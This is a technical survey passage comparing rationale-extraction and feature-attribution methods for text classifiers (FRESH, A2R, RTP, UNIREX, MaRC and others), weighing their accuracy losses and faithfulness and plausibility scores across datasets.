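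The selector can hide a decision about the example review in the same way. It can keep "acting is superb" if it predicts positive or "plot is thin" if it predicts negative, and the classifier will agree in either case. Both rationales look reasonable, but neither shows how the model weighed the acting against the plot, because that happened before the classifier received any text. Jacovi and Goldberg made this objection in 2021. As Brinner and Zarrieß summarise it, training rewards rationales that lead the classifier to the answer the selector has already predicted. Brinner and Zarrieß instead use a single model that classifies the full text and marks the words in the same pass, so the rationale does not determine the decision.

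Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use a model without a separate selector. It classifies each sentence of a document independently and bases its answer on the sentence about which it is most confident. Training multiplies each sentence's loss by a weight computed from that confidence, so the model learns to be confident where it is right and can be trained with ordinary gradients. It is clear why the model selects a particular sentence, because the same network scores them all separately. Glockner and colleagues point out that the chosen sentence may still contain words that made no difference. The method also did badly on film reviews when trained without human rationales, mainly because such reviews contain evidence for both classes, and a model that reads one sentence at a time cannot weigh a thin plot described in one sentence against superb acting described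 in another.

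## Whether the classifier loses accuracy

A classifier that receives only "acting is superb" and "laughed" cannot take the thin plot into account. The selected words Z come from the full text X, so they cannot carry more information about the label Y than X does:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, as in L2X. It follows that the best possible classifier of extracts cannot outperform the best possible classifier of full texts. But real classifiers fall short of the best possible, and an extract can help one by leaving out words that mislead it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a sentiment classifier that assigns a higher probability to the correct label, positive, given only "the greatest family-oriented" than given the whole text.

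Missing words can reduce accuracy, but so can noisy gradients or interlocking during joint training. A method that keeps the whole text may still add terms to the training loss that compete with classification. Post hoc explainers avoid these problems because they start from a finished classifier. Label encoding can hide a drop in accuracy, because accuracy looks excellent when the selector encodes the label in its selection.

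Many texts repeat their evidence, so a classifier may lose little accuracy when most of it is left out. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, took the passages about aroma that people had marked in beer reviews, replaced a share of the words with random words from the rest of the review, and gave the result to a trained select-then-predict classifier. Accuracy rose with the share of genuine words, but more slowly once that share passed 60%. A classifier can therefore do well with a rationale that is far from complete.

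### Losses on biology abstracts and film reviews

Brinner and Zarrieß compared several select-then-predict models with a standard classifier on two datasets. One, INAS, contains the titles and abstracts of 954 papers on invasion biology, which studies species that spread outside their native range. The classifier has to recognise which of ten hypotheses each paper addresses, sometimes more than one. The other dataset is the film reviews with human rationales. The scores are F1 for the predicted classes.

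| Model | INAS abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, full text | 0.776 | 0.965 |
| Two-player model (selector and classifier) | 0.753 | 0.930 |
| Three-player model (adds a complement classifier) | 0.703 | 0.955 |
| A2R | 0.654 | 0.955 |
| A2R with added noise | 0.618 | 0.950 |

Every select-then-predict model scored below the standard classifier on both datasets. The plain two-player model lost the least accuracy on the abstracts but the most on the film reviews, so the additions meant to repair joint training did not reliably reduce the loss.

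The film-review gaps are small in absolute terms. With about 200 test reviews, each error lowers accuracy by half a point, so the standard classifier made about 7 errors, the three-player model and A2R about 9, and the two-player model about 14. If two models are equally good, chance will produce a gap of two or more errors at least half the time. The two-player result is harder to judge because the paper does not list the errors. If that model repeated all seven of the standard classifier's errors and added seven more, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If the two models erred on entirely different reviews, the figure would be 19%. The real figure could be anywhere in between.

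A2R's loss of 12 points on the abstracts is probably real. If the test set contained 200 abstracts, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points, and A2R's loss would be nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The three-player model's loss of 7 points would be weak evidence of a real drop in accuracy, and the two-player model's loss of 2 points could easily be noise.

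These calculations account only for chance in which texts are in the test set. Training the same model twice also gives different results, and Brinner and Zarrieß report one score per model, without the spread. They note that such variation is particularly common on INAS. The eight losses in the table are also not independent evidence, because all four models in a column are compared with the same baseline. A lucky training run of the standard classifier would make all four models look worse.

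Their way of choosing models may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. After each pass through the training data, they scored the model on separate validation texts for both classification and agreement with human rationales. They kept the version with the best combined score, which was not necessarily the most accurate classifier.

### FRESH and the number of words left

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with several random seeds and limited every method to the same share of each text. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual classes. For FRESH, which had four versions, and the model of Lei and colleagues, which had two, each entry is for the model's best version.

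| Texts | Words kept, on average | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 3 of 17 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News items | 6 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 35 of 349 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 218 of 728 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC (reading test) | 59 of 297 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH lost the most accuracy on film-review sentences, where its classifier received only about three words, and the least on complete film reviews and MultiRC, where it received dozens or hundreds. The nine-point loss on sentences is well outside the variation between runs, as full-text scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.90 and FRESH scores from 0.80 to 0.82. On complete film reviews, the ranges overlapped. Picking the best of four versions by test score also slightly inflates FRESH's scores.

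The results for Lei and colleagues' model help to separate the effect of missing words from the effect of difficult training. On film-review sentences, its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the seed. The best run beat every run of FRESH with the same number of words, so that many words are enough for a score of at least 0.84. The gap between 0.84 and the model's average of 0.74 comes from unreliable training. Jain and colleagues also found that joint training tended to produce rationales that covered either all of the text or none of it. They therefore cut the rationales to the permitted length before testing, which may have lowered the scores further, because the classifier had not trained on rationales of that length.

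Chan and colleagues found larger losses for FRESH and A2R. They trained each model three times, using a language model that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. On film reviews, the full-text classifier scored 95.3, FRESH 94.0 and A2R 79.8, with a standard deviation of 7.1 for A2R. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the full-text classifier scored 90.8, FRESH 72.9 and A2R 52.7. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers, accuracy was 63.6% for the full-text model, 24.8% for FRESH and 21.8% for A2R, compared with 20% for guessing.

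A2R's score of 79.8 on film reviews is hard to reconcile with the 95.5 that Brinner and Zarrieß obtained for the same method on the same reviews. They used BERT, which reads at most 510 tokens of text at a time, so they split long reviews into overlapping pieces and combined the results. They also used a later implementation of A2R by other researchers. The difference of almost 16 points is far larger than most gaps between methods, so a poor score may be due more to the implementation than to the method. This may also be true of FRESH, because Chan and colleagues chose words with a three-step approximation of Integrated Gradients and acknowledge that more steps usually give more faithful word scores.

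### Recent select-then-predict models

The method that Liu, Deng and colleagues propose, called N2R, changes what the selector learns from. In an ordinary two-player model, the selector learns from the classifier's errors. Once it has found "superb", the classifier is usually right, and the selector gains little by adding "laughed". N2R instead trains the selector to maximise the length of the vector that the classifier's network computes for the extract:

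selector loss = −log ‖Enc(Z)‖

Enc(Z) is that vector for the selected words Z, and ‖Enc(Z)‖ is its length. The idea is based on earlier findings that a network tends to produce longer vectors for inputs like its training data than for unfamiliar ones. The classifier still trains on the usual prediction error.

With BERT and about 10% of the words, N2R was 93.5% accurate on beer appearance and 91.0% on aroma. The plain two-player model scored 91.5% and 84.0% with about the same share of the words. The 2-point gap on appearance is about the size of the variation between runs, but the 7-point gap on aroma is clearly larger.

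The result on aroma suggests that accuracy depends on how the selector is trained as well as how many words it keeps. However, Liu and colleagues copied the two-player model's scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining the model. Both models classify extracts, so the comparison does not show how close N2R's accuracy comes to that of a classifier that receives the full reviews.

They also tested A2I, the method that uses an attacker to stop the classifier from relying on meaningless patterns. With a smaller recurrent network in place of BERT, A2I scored 81.0% on appearance and 82.7% on aroma, compared with 78.2% and 81.7% for the plain two-player model. On hotel reviews, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. If the attacker leads the classifier to ignore some real evidence, the effect was too small to lower overall accuracy on these datasets.

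### RTP: classifying the full text and marking it in one pass

Brinner and Zarrieß designed their rationalized transformer predictor, RTP, so that the classifier never has to learn from an extract. A single transformer reads the full text and produces both the class probabilities and the masks. It computes the probabilities from a special token that represents the whole text. It also computes a weight and a width for every class from each word's representation, and MaRC's formula turns these into one mask per class. For the example review, the mask for positive might keep "acting is superb" and the mask for negative "plot is thin".

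Training repeats the following steps for each text:

1. The model reads the full text and outputs the class probabilities and the masks.
2. For each correct class, the program uses the mask to make a masked copy and its complement, as in MaRC.
3. The same model classifies the masked copy and the complement.
4. The program adjusts the model to classify the full text better and to produce better masks. When it computes this adjustment, it treats the weights used in step 3 as constants.

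Suppose "superb" has a mask value of 0.4 and the model gives the masked copy a 0.70 probability of being positive. The program computes that a higher mask value would raise this probability, so it adjusts the model to give "superb" a higher value in step 1. The program does not train the model to answer "positive" for the masked copy. If it did, the model could reduce the loss by learning to recognise fragments, even if the masks stayed poor.

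The complete objective is

loss = 2 · CE(full text) + Σ_c [5 · CE(masked copy for c) + 5 · max(0, p_c(complement) − α)] + 3 · Ω_λ + 3 · Ω_σ

where the sum covers the correct classes. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a text with one correct class is −log of the probability that the model gives to that class. The term with p_c(complement), the probability of class c on the complement, penalises evidence that the mask has missed, but only while that probability exceeds a small threshold α. Nothing is gained by pushing it all the way to zero.

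Ω_λ keeps the masks short. For a correct class, it is 0.2 times the squared average of the mask, plus 0.001 times the average. For other classes, the 0.2 falls to 0.05, because no other term pushes those masks to keep words. Ω_σ is 0.02 times the average of (σ − 3)², summed over the classes, where σ is a word's width. It pulls the widths towards 3, which favours phrases over single words.

The probabilities assumed earlier for the example review are 0.90 for the full text, 0.85 for the rationale and 0.30 for the rest. With α = 0.1, the classification term is 2 · 0.105 = 0.21, and the two terms for the copies add up to 5 · 0.163 + 5 · 0.20 = 1.81. The masks can account for most of the loss even when the classifier is already doing well.

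Brinner and Zarrieß expect no loss of accuracy, since the classifier trains on unaltered text. But the same network produces the class probabilities and the masks, so the mask terms still change the shared layers through step 1. A change that improves the masks could in principle make the features less useful for classification. The design removes the loss of accuracy from missing words and the risk of interlocking, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will be as accurate as one trained alone.

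RTP's F1 score was 0.777 on the abstracts and 0.975 on the film reviews, compared with 0.776 and 0.965 for the standard classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the gains to variation between training runs. On the film reviews, the gain is about two fewer errors. The results are good evidence against a large loss, but a single run on 200 reviews could not reveal a loss of one point.

RTP can match the accuracy of the classifier it replaces and still make different decisions, because two models can each make seven errors on different reviews. RTP explains only its own decisions, so someone who has to account for decisions an existing classifier has already made still needs a post hoc method.

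### Training a model to name a sufficient set of words

Bassan and colleagues also train one network to output a class and a mask, but they let the masked copies change the classifier. Their method, sufficient subset training, selects every word whose mask value reaches 0.5. It then replaces the other words and runs the network again. The loss has three parts:

loss = CE(full text, correct label) + CE(altered text, predicted label) + ξ · (sum of the mask values)

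The second term uses the label the network predicts from the full text, even when that label is wrong, and trains the network to predict the same label from the selected words alone. The last term keeps the selection small, and a larger ξ makes it smaller. One version replaces the unselected words with mask tokens, and the other replaces them with random words.

The method partly resembles Hase and colleagues' training on randomly masked texts, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Bassan and colleagues object that random masking may remove words the classifier needs. In their own method, the network learns which words it can do without.

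Accuracy on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database fell by 0.89 points with mask tokens and 0.87 with random words. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, it fell by 0.32 points with mask tokens and 0.61 with random words. If the film reviews were the standard test set of 25,000, a fall of 0.87 points is about 220 additional errors, too many to attribute to the choice of test reviews. However, the paper does not report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so one unlucky run might account for part of the fall.

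Accuracy fell further on some image tasks, by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 4.7 points on ImageNet (photographs). Bassan and colleagues note that giving the explanation terms less weight would preserve accuracy but might make the explanations worse. On handwritten digits, filling the gaps with random values raised accuracy by 0.36 points, while filling them with zeros lowered it by 1.26. Bassan and colleagues suspect that a fixed filler pushes the network harder towards unnatural inputs. The text results do not show the same pattern, since the mask token did slightly worse than random words on film reviews but better on SNLI.

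### UNIREX: adding faithfulness and human marks to the loss

UNIREX, by Chan and colleagues, gives its classifier the full text too, and trains it to make the rationale score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An extractor scores the words, and the program keeps the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% in turn. For each of these rationales r of a text x, the classifier's loss includes

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x∖r)) + m

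sufficiency loss = max(−m′, CE(r) − CE(x)) + m′

The margins m and m′ keep the program from making the differences ever larger. For the example review, CE is 0.11 on the full text, 0.16 on the rationale and 1.20 on the rest. With a margin of 1, the comprehensiveness loss is zero because the difference of −1.10 is below −1.

Adding the ordinary classification loss shows how these terms could reduce accuracy. Chan and colleagues found that weights of 0.5 for each usually worked best. Leaving out the margins, the total is then

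CE(x) + 0.5 · [CE(x) − CE(x∖r)] + 0.5 · [CE(r) − CE(x)]

Until the comprehensiveness term reaches its margin, the two additional CE(x) terms cancel, so the classifier has the usual incentive to classify the full text correctly. After that, the comprehensiveness term has no effect and only 0.5 · CE(x) is left. The incentive is then half as strong, because the classifier can also improve its sufficiency by doing worse on the full text.

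No gradient passes through the choice of top words, because each word is either selected or not. The extractor therefore learns only from human rationales, while the classifier learns to depend on the words the extractor picks. The two can be separate networks or share an encoder, in which case all the losses affect the shared layers. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. The measure is accuracy for film-review sentences and CoS-E, and macro F1 for the other datasets.

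| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | No faithfulness loss, separate networks | UNIREX, separate networks | UNIREX, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 93.8 ± 0.6 | 94.9 ± 0.4 | 93.8 ± 0.5 | 93.7 ± 0.7 |
| Film reviews | 95.3 ± 0.7 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 94.3 ± 1.6 | 94.8 ± 0.8 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 ± 1.3 | 64.1 ± 0.5 | 62.5 ± 1.3 | 62.1 ± 2.1 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 69.9 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
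| e-SNLI | 90.8 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.3 | 90.5 ± 0.1 | 90.6 ± 0.1 |

In the version without a faithfulness loss, the classifier is a separate network that learns only from the classification loss, just like the ordinary classifier, yet it scored 1.1 points higher on film-review sentences. Averages of three runs can therefore differ by about a point by chance, even when the classifiers learn from the same loss.

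By that standard, most of UNIREX's individual losses are inconclusive. They are more informative together, because the two full versions of UNIREX scored lower than the ordinary classifier in nine of ten comparisons and tied with it in the other. The average loss was 0.9 points with separate networks and 0.6 with a shared encoder. A small real loss seems likely, though the comparisons are not independent because both versions share a baseline on each dataset.

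The loss was larger on unfamiliar texts. Chan and colleagues trained models on film-review sentences and tested them on Yelp and Amazon reviews, mainly to see whether the explanations would remain faithful. The ordinary classifier scored 92.5 on Yelp and 91.1 on Amazon. UNIREX with a shared encoder scored 86.6 and 81.8, although it had been almost level on film-review sentences. With separate networks it scored 92.4 and 89.4. The shared version's Amazon scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 7.6), but its 6-point loss on Yelp was well beyond the variation. A test on the same kind of text as the training data can therefore miss much of the loss of accuracy from changing a classifier.

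### Teaching the classifier to rely on human rationales

Human rationales can also shape the classifier directly, without an extractor. Resck and colleagues train a classifier to respond more strongly to the words people marked than to random words from the same text. Any post hoc method can then explain the new classifier. They combine two losses:

loss = w₁ · CE(full text) + w₂ · rationale loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

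rationale loss = −log [exp g(human rationale) / Σ_j exp g(word set j)]

Here g is the classifier's score for the correct class before it converts the scores to probabilities. The sum covers the human rationale and, in the main experiments, two random sets of words. Suppose the rationale of the example review scores 2 and the random sets score 0.5 and 0. The rationale loss is then 0.31, compared with 1.10 if all three scored the same.

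This loss compares sets of words, not classes, so a classifier trained on it alone cannot learn to tell positive from negative. Resck and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as w₂ grows, because the classifier trains increasingly on inputs unlike the full texts it will classify. They used an optimisation program to choose about 30 pairs of weights for each classifier, then trained a model with each pair to trace how much accuracy the classifier loses for each gain in plausibility.

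On HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech, a small version of BERT started with an accuracy of 84.8%. The selected model lost 0.8 points of accuracy and gained 1.1 points in agreement with human rationales, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Across three datasets and two small BERT models, accuracy changed by between −0.84 and +0.37 points. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost more accuracy, dropping 9.35 points on HateXplain while gaining 7.0 points in agreement. The selected version of that classifier had a w₁ of only 0.002.

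The changes for the BERT models are small, but Resck and colleagues picked each model by eye from its results on the test data, which favours models that happened to do well there. They also trained only the final classification layer on the combined loss and left the rest of the language model unchanged. This limits how much accuracy the model can lose, but also how far it can change what it relies on. On film reviews, one or two reviews out of 360 would be enough to produce the changes of −0.28, +0.28 and +0.56 points.

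They also compared their method with BERT-HateXplain, which trains a model's attention weights to match the human marks. On a three-class version of the data, BERT-HateXplain was more accurate (67.5% against 66.5%), but their method had a higher agreement score (73.0 against 72.0).

Human rationales can also improve accuracy, by showing a classifier evidence that it would otherwise need many more examples to find. When Jain and colleagues used human rationales to train the selectors, on the abstracts of medical trials FRESH improved slightly and the model of Lei and colleagues improved considerably, but neither improved on MultiRC. A model that Brinner and Zarrieß trained on human rationales scored 0.980 on film reviews, compared with 0.965 for the standard classifier, but 0.730 on the biology abstracts, compared with 0.776 for the standard classifier.

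In two studies, sufficiency scores, which measure how well a classifier can decide from rationales alone, did not reliably predict whether rationales would help. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) added only rationales with good sufficiency scores to its training data of cancer pathology reports. Overall performance improved, but when training data were scarce the results were inconsistent, and performance fell for cancers of the colon and the thyroid. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* also found that a good score did not predict whether human rationales would improve classification.

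## Which explanations are more faithful and which agree more with people

Most comparisons between trained explainers and per-instance methods change several things at once, including the aim of the explanation and the classifier it explains. Brinner and Zarrieß come closest to a controlled test because they ran three methods with nearly the same aim on the same texts. MaRC optimises a mask for each text, an L2E student learns to predict MaRC's masks, and RTP learns to produce masks of the same form inside the classifier. All three are meant to mark phrases that are enough to indicate the class and whose removal leaves little evidence for it.

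### Three methods with one aim

Brinner and Zarrieß ran MaRC on the training texts, sorted the mask values into five bins and trained the student network to predict each word's bin. To score a word in a new text, they multiplied each bin's average value by its predicted probability and added the results. For example, if the top three bins have averages of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the word "superb", its score is 0.05 + 0.21 + 0.54 = 0.80.

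MaRC, the student and Shapley sampling all explained the same standard classifier, while RTP explained its own decisions. These are the results on film reviews with the fuller human annotations:

| Method | Token F1 | IoU F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.404 | 0.181 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| MaRC's student (L2E-MaRC) | 0.460 | 0.126 | −0.016 | 0.652 |
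| RTP | 0.466 | 0.203 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.390 | 0.082 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Random ranking | 0.326 | 0.061 | 0.227 | 0.238 |

And these are the results on INAS, the abstracts about invasion biology:

| Method | Token F1 | IoU F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| MaRC's student (L2E-MaRC) | 0.359 | 0.174 | 0.044 | 0.503 |
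| RTP | 0.362 | 0.226 | 0.088 | 0.697 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.301 | 0.084 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Random ranking | 0.255 | 0.067 | 0.194 | 0.191 |

The differences in token F1 are larger than they look, because averaging over nineteen rationale lengths narrows the range of possible scores. If people had marked 31% of the words in every film review, a perfect ranking would score about 0.68. MaRC's score is about a fifth of the way from a random ranking's to a perfect one's, and the student's and RTP's scores are about two fifths of the way.

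Brinner and Zarrieß also took as many top-scoring words from each text as the annotators had marked. On film reviews, the annotators had marked 42% of MaRC's words, 53% of the student's, 54% of RTP's and 43% of those from Shapley sampling. The student learned only from MaRC's masks, but it agreed with the annotators more than MaRC did and almost as much as RTP. Most of the gain in word-level agreement therefore seems to come from learning across many texts, whether or not the explainer is part of the classifier.

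The student's faithfulness scores on film reviews were also better than MaRC's when both explained the same classifier. On the abstracts, the student's comprehensiveness was slightly better and its sufficiency slightly worse. This is surprising because MaRC runs the classifier hundreds of times on each text it explains, while the student does not run it at all.

Shapley sampling, however, beat the student on both faithfulness scores on both datasets. With the classifier held fixed, a per-instance method therefore gave the most faithful explanations by these measures, though its calculation closely resembles that of the scores. MaRC was also a weak baseline on film reviews, where its comprehensiveness was the lowest of the five per-instance methods, behind Integrated Gradients (0.484), occlusion (0.569) and LIME (0.603). The student's lead over MaRC shows that training can improve on that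 method, but not that training beats separate optimisation in general.

Training also reduced IoU F1, which measures the overlap with whole human-marked phrases, with the student scoring lower than MaRC on both datasets. This is probably because the student predicts a bin for each word separately, whereas in MaRC and RTP each word's weight spreads to its neighbours. The student might give "acting" and "superb" high scores and "is" a low one, so that a cut-off splits "acting is superb" in two. If this is right, training the student to predict MaRC's weights and widths might recover the lost overlap.

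RTP's weak point was its sufficiency score on the abstracts, which was 0.088 compared with 0.040 for MaRC. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that sufficiency favours selecting isolated, strongly predictive words, which RTP's training discourages. But MaRC's penalties discourage this too, so it does not explain the gap. The two methods also explained different classifiers, which may matter more.

### Scores from different classifiers

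Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the classifier as well as on the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two tiny classifiers that add up the weights of four words. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. A perfect explanation lists these weights. Removing the words one by one, most important first, lowers the first classifier's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second classifier the average is 0.90. Both explanations are completely faithful, but the second scores better because its classifier relies on fewer words.

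The effect is large in real classifiers. On Yelp reviews of at most twelve words, Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal to find the highest comprehensiveness that any explanation could reach. It was typically around 0.8 for one classifier and 0.3 for another. They recommend rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that classifier and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

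Rescaling hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods for a single classifier, but it often changed the ranking of classifiers. The paper advises rescaling even when comparing two classifiers that differ only in the random seed used in training.

RTP's comprehensiveness of 0.851 on film reviews therefore cannot be ranked against Shapley sampling's 0.827, because the highest possible score is unknown for either classifier. MaRC's 0.478, however, was far below what was possible, since Shapley sampling reached 0.827 on the same standard classifier.

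A little arithmetic shows how much the classifier could matter on the abstracts. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness removes the probability for the full text:

[p(x) − p(x∖r)] − [p(x) − p(r)] = p(r) − p(x∖r)

Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is 0.609 for RTP and 0.599 for Shapley sampling, so the two methods are almost level. RTP's comprehensiveness is 0.110 higher, but its sufficiency is 0.100 worse. A classifier that was about 0.10 more confident on full abstracts would produce nearly the same pattern, even if the explanations were no better or worse. MaRC's difference is 0.419, so confidence on full texts cannot explain RTP's lead over MaRC, although the two classifiers may also respond differently to fragments.

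Using MaRC and Shapley sampling to explain RTP's own network would largely settle the matter, because all the scores would then refer to one classifier. This is possible because the network outputs class probabilities for any text. Brinner and Zarrieß don't report this comparison, nor do they report results for a random ranking on the same network, which would show how easily its probabilities fall when words are missing.

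### Model selection, computing budgets and the overall score

Human annotations also contributed somewhat to RTP's agreement with people, because Brinner and Zarrieß chose which version of the model to keep partly by its agreement with annotators. They measured this agreement by the average of five measures for the abstracts and by the area under the precision-recall curve for the film reviews. Choosing among a few versions uses much less information than training on human annotations, but it favours versions that agree with people. Per-instance methods have no versions of an explainer to choose from, and someone without annotated texts could not choose RTP's version this way.

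The per-instance methods also used very different amounts of computation. LIME ran the classifier only 50 times per text to estimate scores for up to about 500 words. Many different sets of word scores fit 50 outputs equally well, so this was a poor test of LIME. It still beat MaRC on both faithfulness scores on film reviews. Even Shapley sampling, which used 25 random orders, might improve with more, because its rankings still vary somewhat between runs.

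Finally, Brinner and Zarrieß combine the results into an overall score:

overall score = token F1 + IoU F1 + comprehensiveness − sufficiency

On the abstracts, this sum is 0.974 for MaRC, 0.984 for Shapley sampling and 0.992 for the student. The totals are close even though MaRC's overlap with human phrases is more than two and a half times that of Shapley sampling, and Shapley sampling is clearly ahead on faithfulness. The parts of the sum also have different ranges. On film reviews, RTP leads MaRC by 0.522, of which 0.373 comes from comprehensiveness, the score most affected by the change of classifier. RTP leads Shapley sampling by 0.221, nearly all of it from agreement with people. Someone auditing a classifier or designing highlights for readers would want to see the component scores separately.

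### Why might training on many texts help?

Brinner and Zarrieß think the student and RTP succeed because they overfit less. Optimising an input against a fixed network often produces patterns that change the output but mean nothing to a person. MaRC's noise and penalties reduce this problem, but Brinner and Zarrieß still expect some stray phrases.

Suppose a quirk in the classifier's millions of parameters means that keeping "but the" raises its confidence in the example review. MaRC then includes the phrase in its mask. In another review, a similar quirk might affect "of a". A student trained on both masks cannot predict which of these phrases will matter next, so it gives them all low scores, while "superb" gets a high score because it helps in many reviews. RTP also learns from many texts, so the accidental signals tend to cancel out there too.

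The same averaging could also make explanations less faithful. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, the signals that survive training correspond to "features that are generally indicative of the respective class". But suppose the classifier labelled the example review positive mainly because of "start to finish", a phrase that appears in few other reviews. Because the phrase seldom recurs, its real influence can't be distinguished from an accidental one during training, and the explainer learns to mark "superb" and "laughed" instead. People would mark those words too, so the explanation would agree more with people despite being less faithful.

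The student's better faithfulness scores on film reviews suggest that it did not mostly discard real influences. If it had, removing its chosen words should have lowered the classifier's confidence by less than removing MaRC's. But an average over about 200 reviews can hide a few in which the classifier did something odd, and explanations may matter most for those reviews.

Knowing which words are typical of a class is also enough for a fairly good faithfulness score. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) gave GPT-4 a newsgroup post and the topic that a BERT classifier had predicted, and asked it for the most influential words. GPT-4 had no access to the classifier, but its choices had a comprehensiveness of 0.58, compared with 0.44 for attention weights and 0.22 for Integrated Gradients, which both use the classifier's internal values. LIME reached 0.69 and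 Shapley values 0.89. The gap between GPT-4 and Shapley values gives a rough idea of how much faithfulness is lost by explaining a classifier without running it.

A third possibility is that MaRC often fails to find a good mask. An overfitted mask should score especially well on the quantity it was optimised for. MaRC's loss rewards a low probability for the text without the rationale, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures, yet the student scored better on comprehensiveness. MaRC's masks may depend on quirks of the blend of words and padding that disappear when the scoring procedure removes whole words. Or its optimiser may stop at a poor solution. De Cao and colleagues compared a similar gradient-based search, run separately for each sentence, with an exact search on a small sentiment classifier. The gradient-based search found the best possible set of words for only 33% of the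 sentences.

Computing MaRC's loss for the student's masks takes little computation and could distinguish between these explanations. If the loss is lower than for MaRC's own masks, MaRC was optimising badly. If it is higher but the student's explanations still score better, MaRC was overfitting. Averaging several MaRC runs on the same text, each with different random noise, would also show how much of the benefit requires other texts.

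### Tests with planted evidence

It is harder to test whether a trained explainer misses unusual evidence, because nobody knows what an ordinary classifier relied on. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a shortcut for the classifier to use, as Zhou and Shah did by inserting telltale text into film-review sentences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that human rationales cannot provide such an answer.

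The shortcut would have to be rare in the texts the explainer learns from. If half the training reviews contain it, a trained explainer will learn to mark it just as it does "superb". A clearer test would include the shortcut in the classifier's training texts but not in the student's. MaRC could still find it in a new review by running the classifier, but the student would not have learned to mark it. RTP learns to classify and explain from the same texts, so the shortcut would have to be common enough for the classifier to learn but too rare to have much effect on the masks. Brinner and Zarrieß did not run a test with planted shortcuts.

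The closest test of the overfitting explanation uses graphs instead of texts. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) trained a network on graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges to decide whether one colour was more common than another. The network was always right, so it must have counted the edges of both colours. When the first colour was more common, the correct explanation therefore consists of all the edges of these two colours and no others. The researchers compared trained masks with masks optimised separately for each graph, using the same objective.

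| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained masks | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Masks optimised for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Exact search for the smallest set | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |

Separate optimisation usually kept a single edge of the more common colour, which is enough for the right answer. This is the hindsight bias already seen with digits. The trained masks did far better, but they differed both in being trained and in coming from a network with no access to later layers. Another method, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe as trained but able to use later layers, reached an F1 of only 52.6. This suggests that training alone may not be enough, although that method also had a different objective. Integrated Gradients explains each graph separately and scored 90.8, so per-instance methods can do well here.

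A similar contrast appeared in a real question-answering network with three graph layers. The trained masks placed 51.6% of the kept edges in the bottom layer, while separate optimisation placed 0.4% there and 91.0% in the top layer. Removing the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26 points and removing the top layer lowered it by 7, so the trained masks more accurately reflected which layers the network relied on.

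These results support training an explainer across examples, but they do not test whether a trained explainer misses unusual evidence, because every graph in the counting task follows the same rule.

An experiment on beer reviews gives some evidence of that problem. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave 12,000 reviews random labels, so that the original words no longer predicted the label. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative, so a classifier could reach high accuracy only by using the articles. They trained two select-then-predict models, the REINFORCE model of Lei and colleagues and the HardKuma model of Bastings and colleagues. Both were over 97% accurate. They also marked the articles almost perfectly, except for one version of HardKuma.

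In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were all "the" or all "a", chosen at random. The selectors still learned to mark almost only articles, but they included some from the uninformative half and missed some from the informative half. The problem was worse for the REINFORCE model.

An explainer that learns what is typical can be expected to make this kind of mistake, but Zhou and colleagues think the difficulty of training with REINFORCE may be partly responsible. The experiment shows that trained selectors can mark misleading look-alikes. It does not show that MaRC would have avoided them, because Zhou and colleagues did not run a per-instance method on the same classifiers.

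### Tests with a randomised classifier

Another test is whether explanations change when the classifier does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces some or all of a network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the explanations before and after. If the explanations hardly change, they cannot depend much on what the network had learned.

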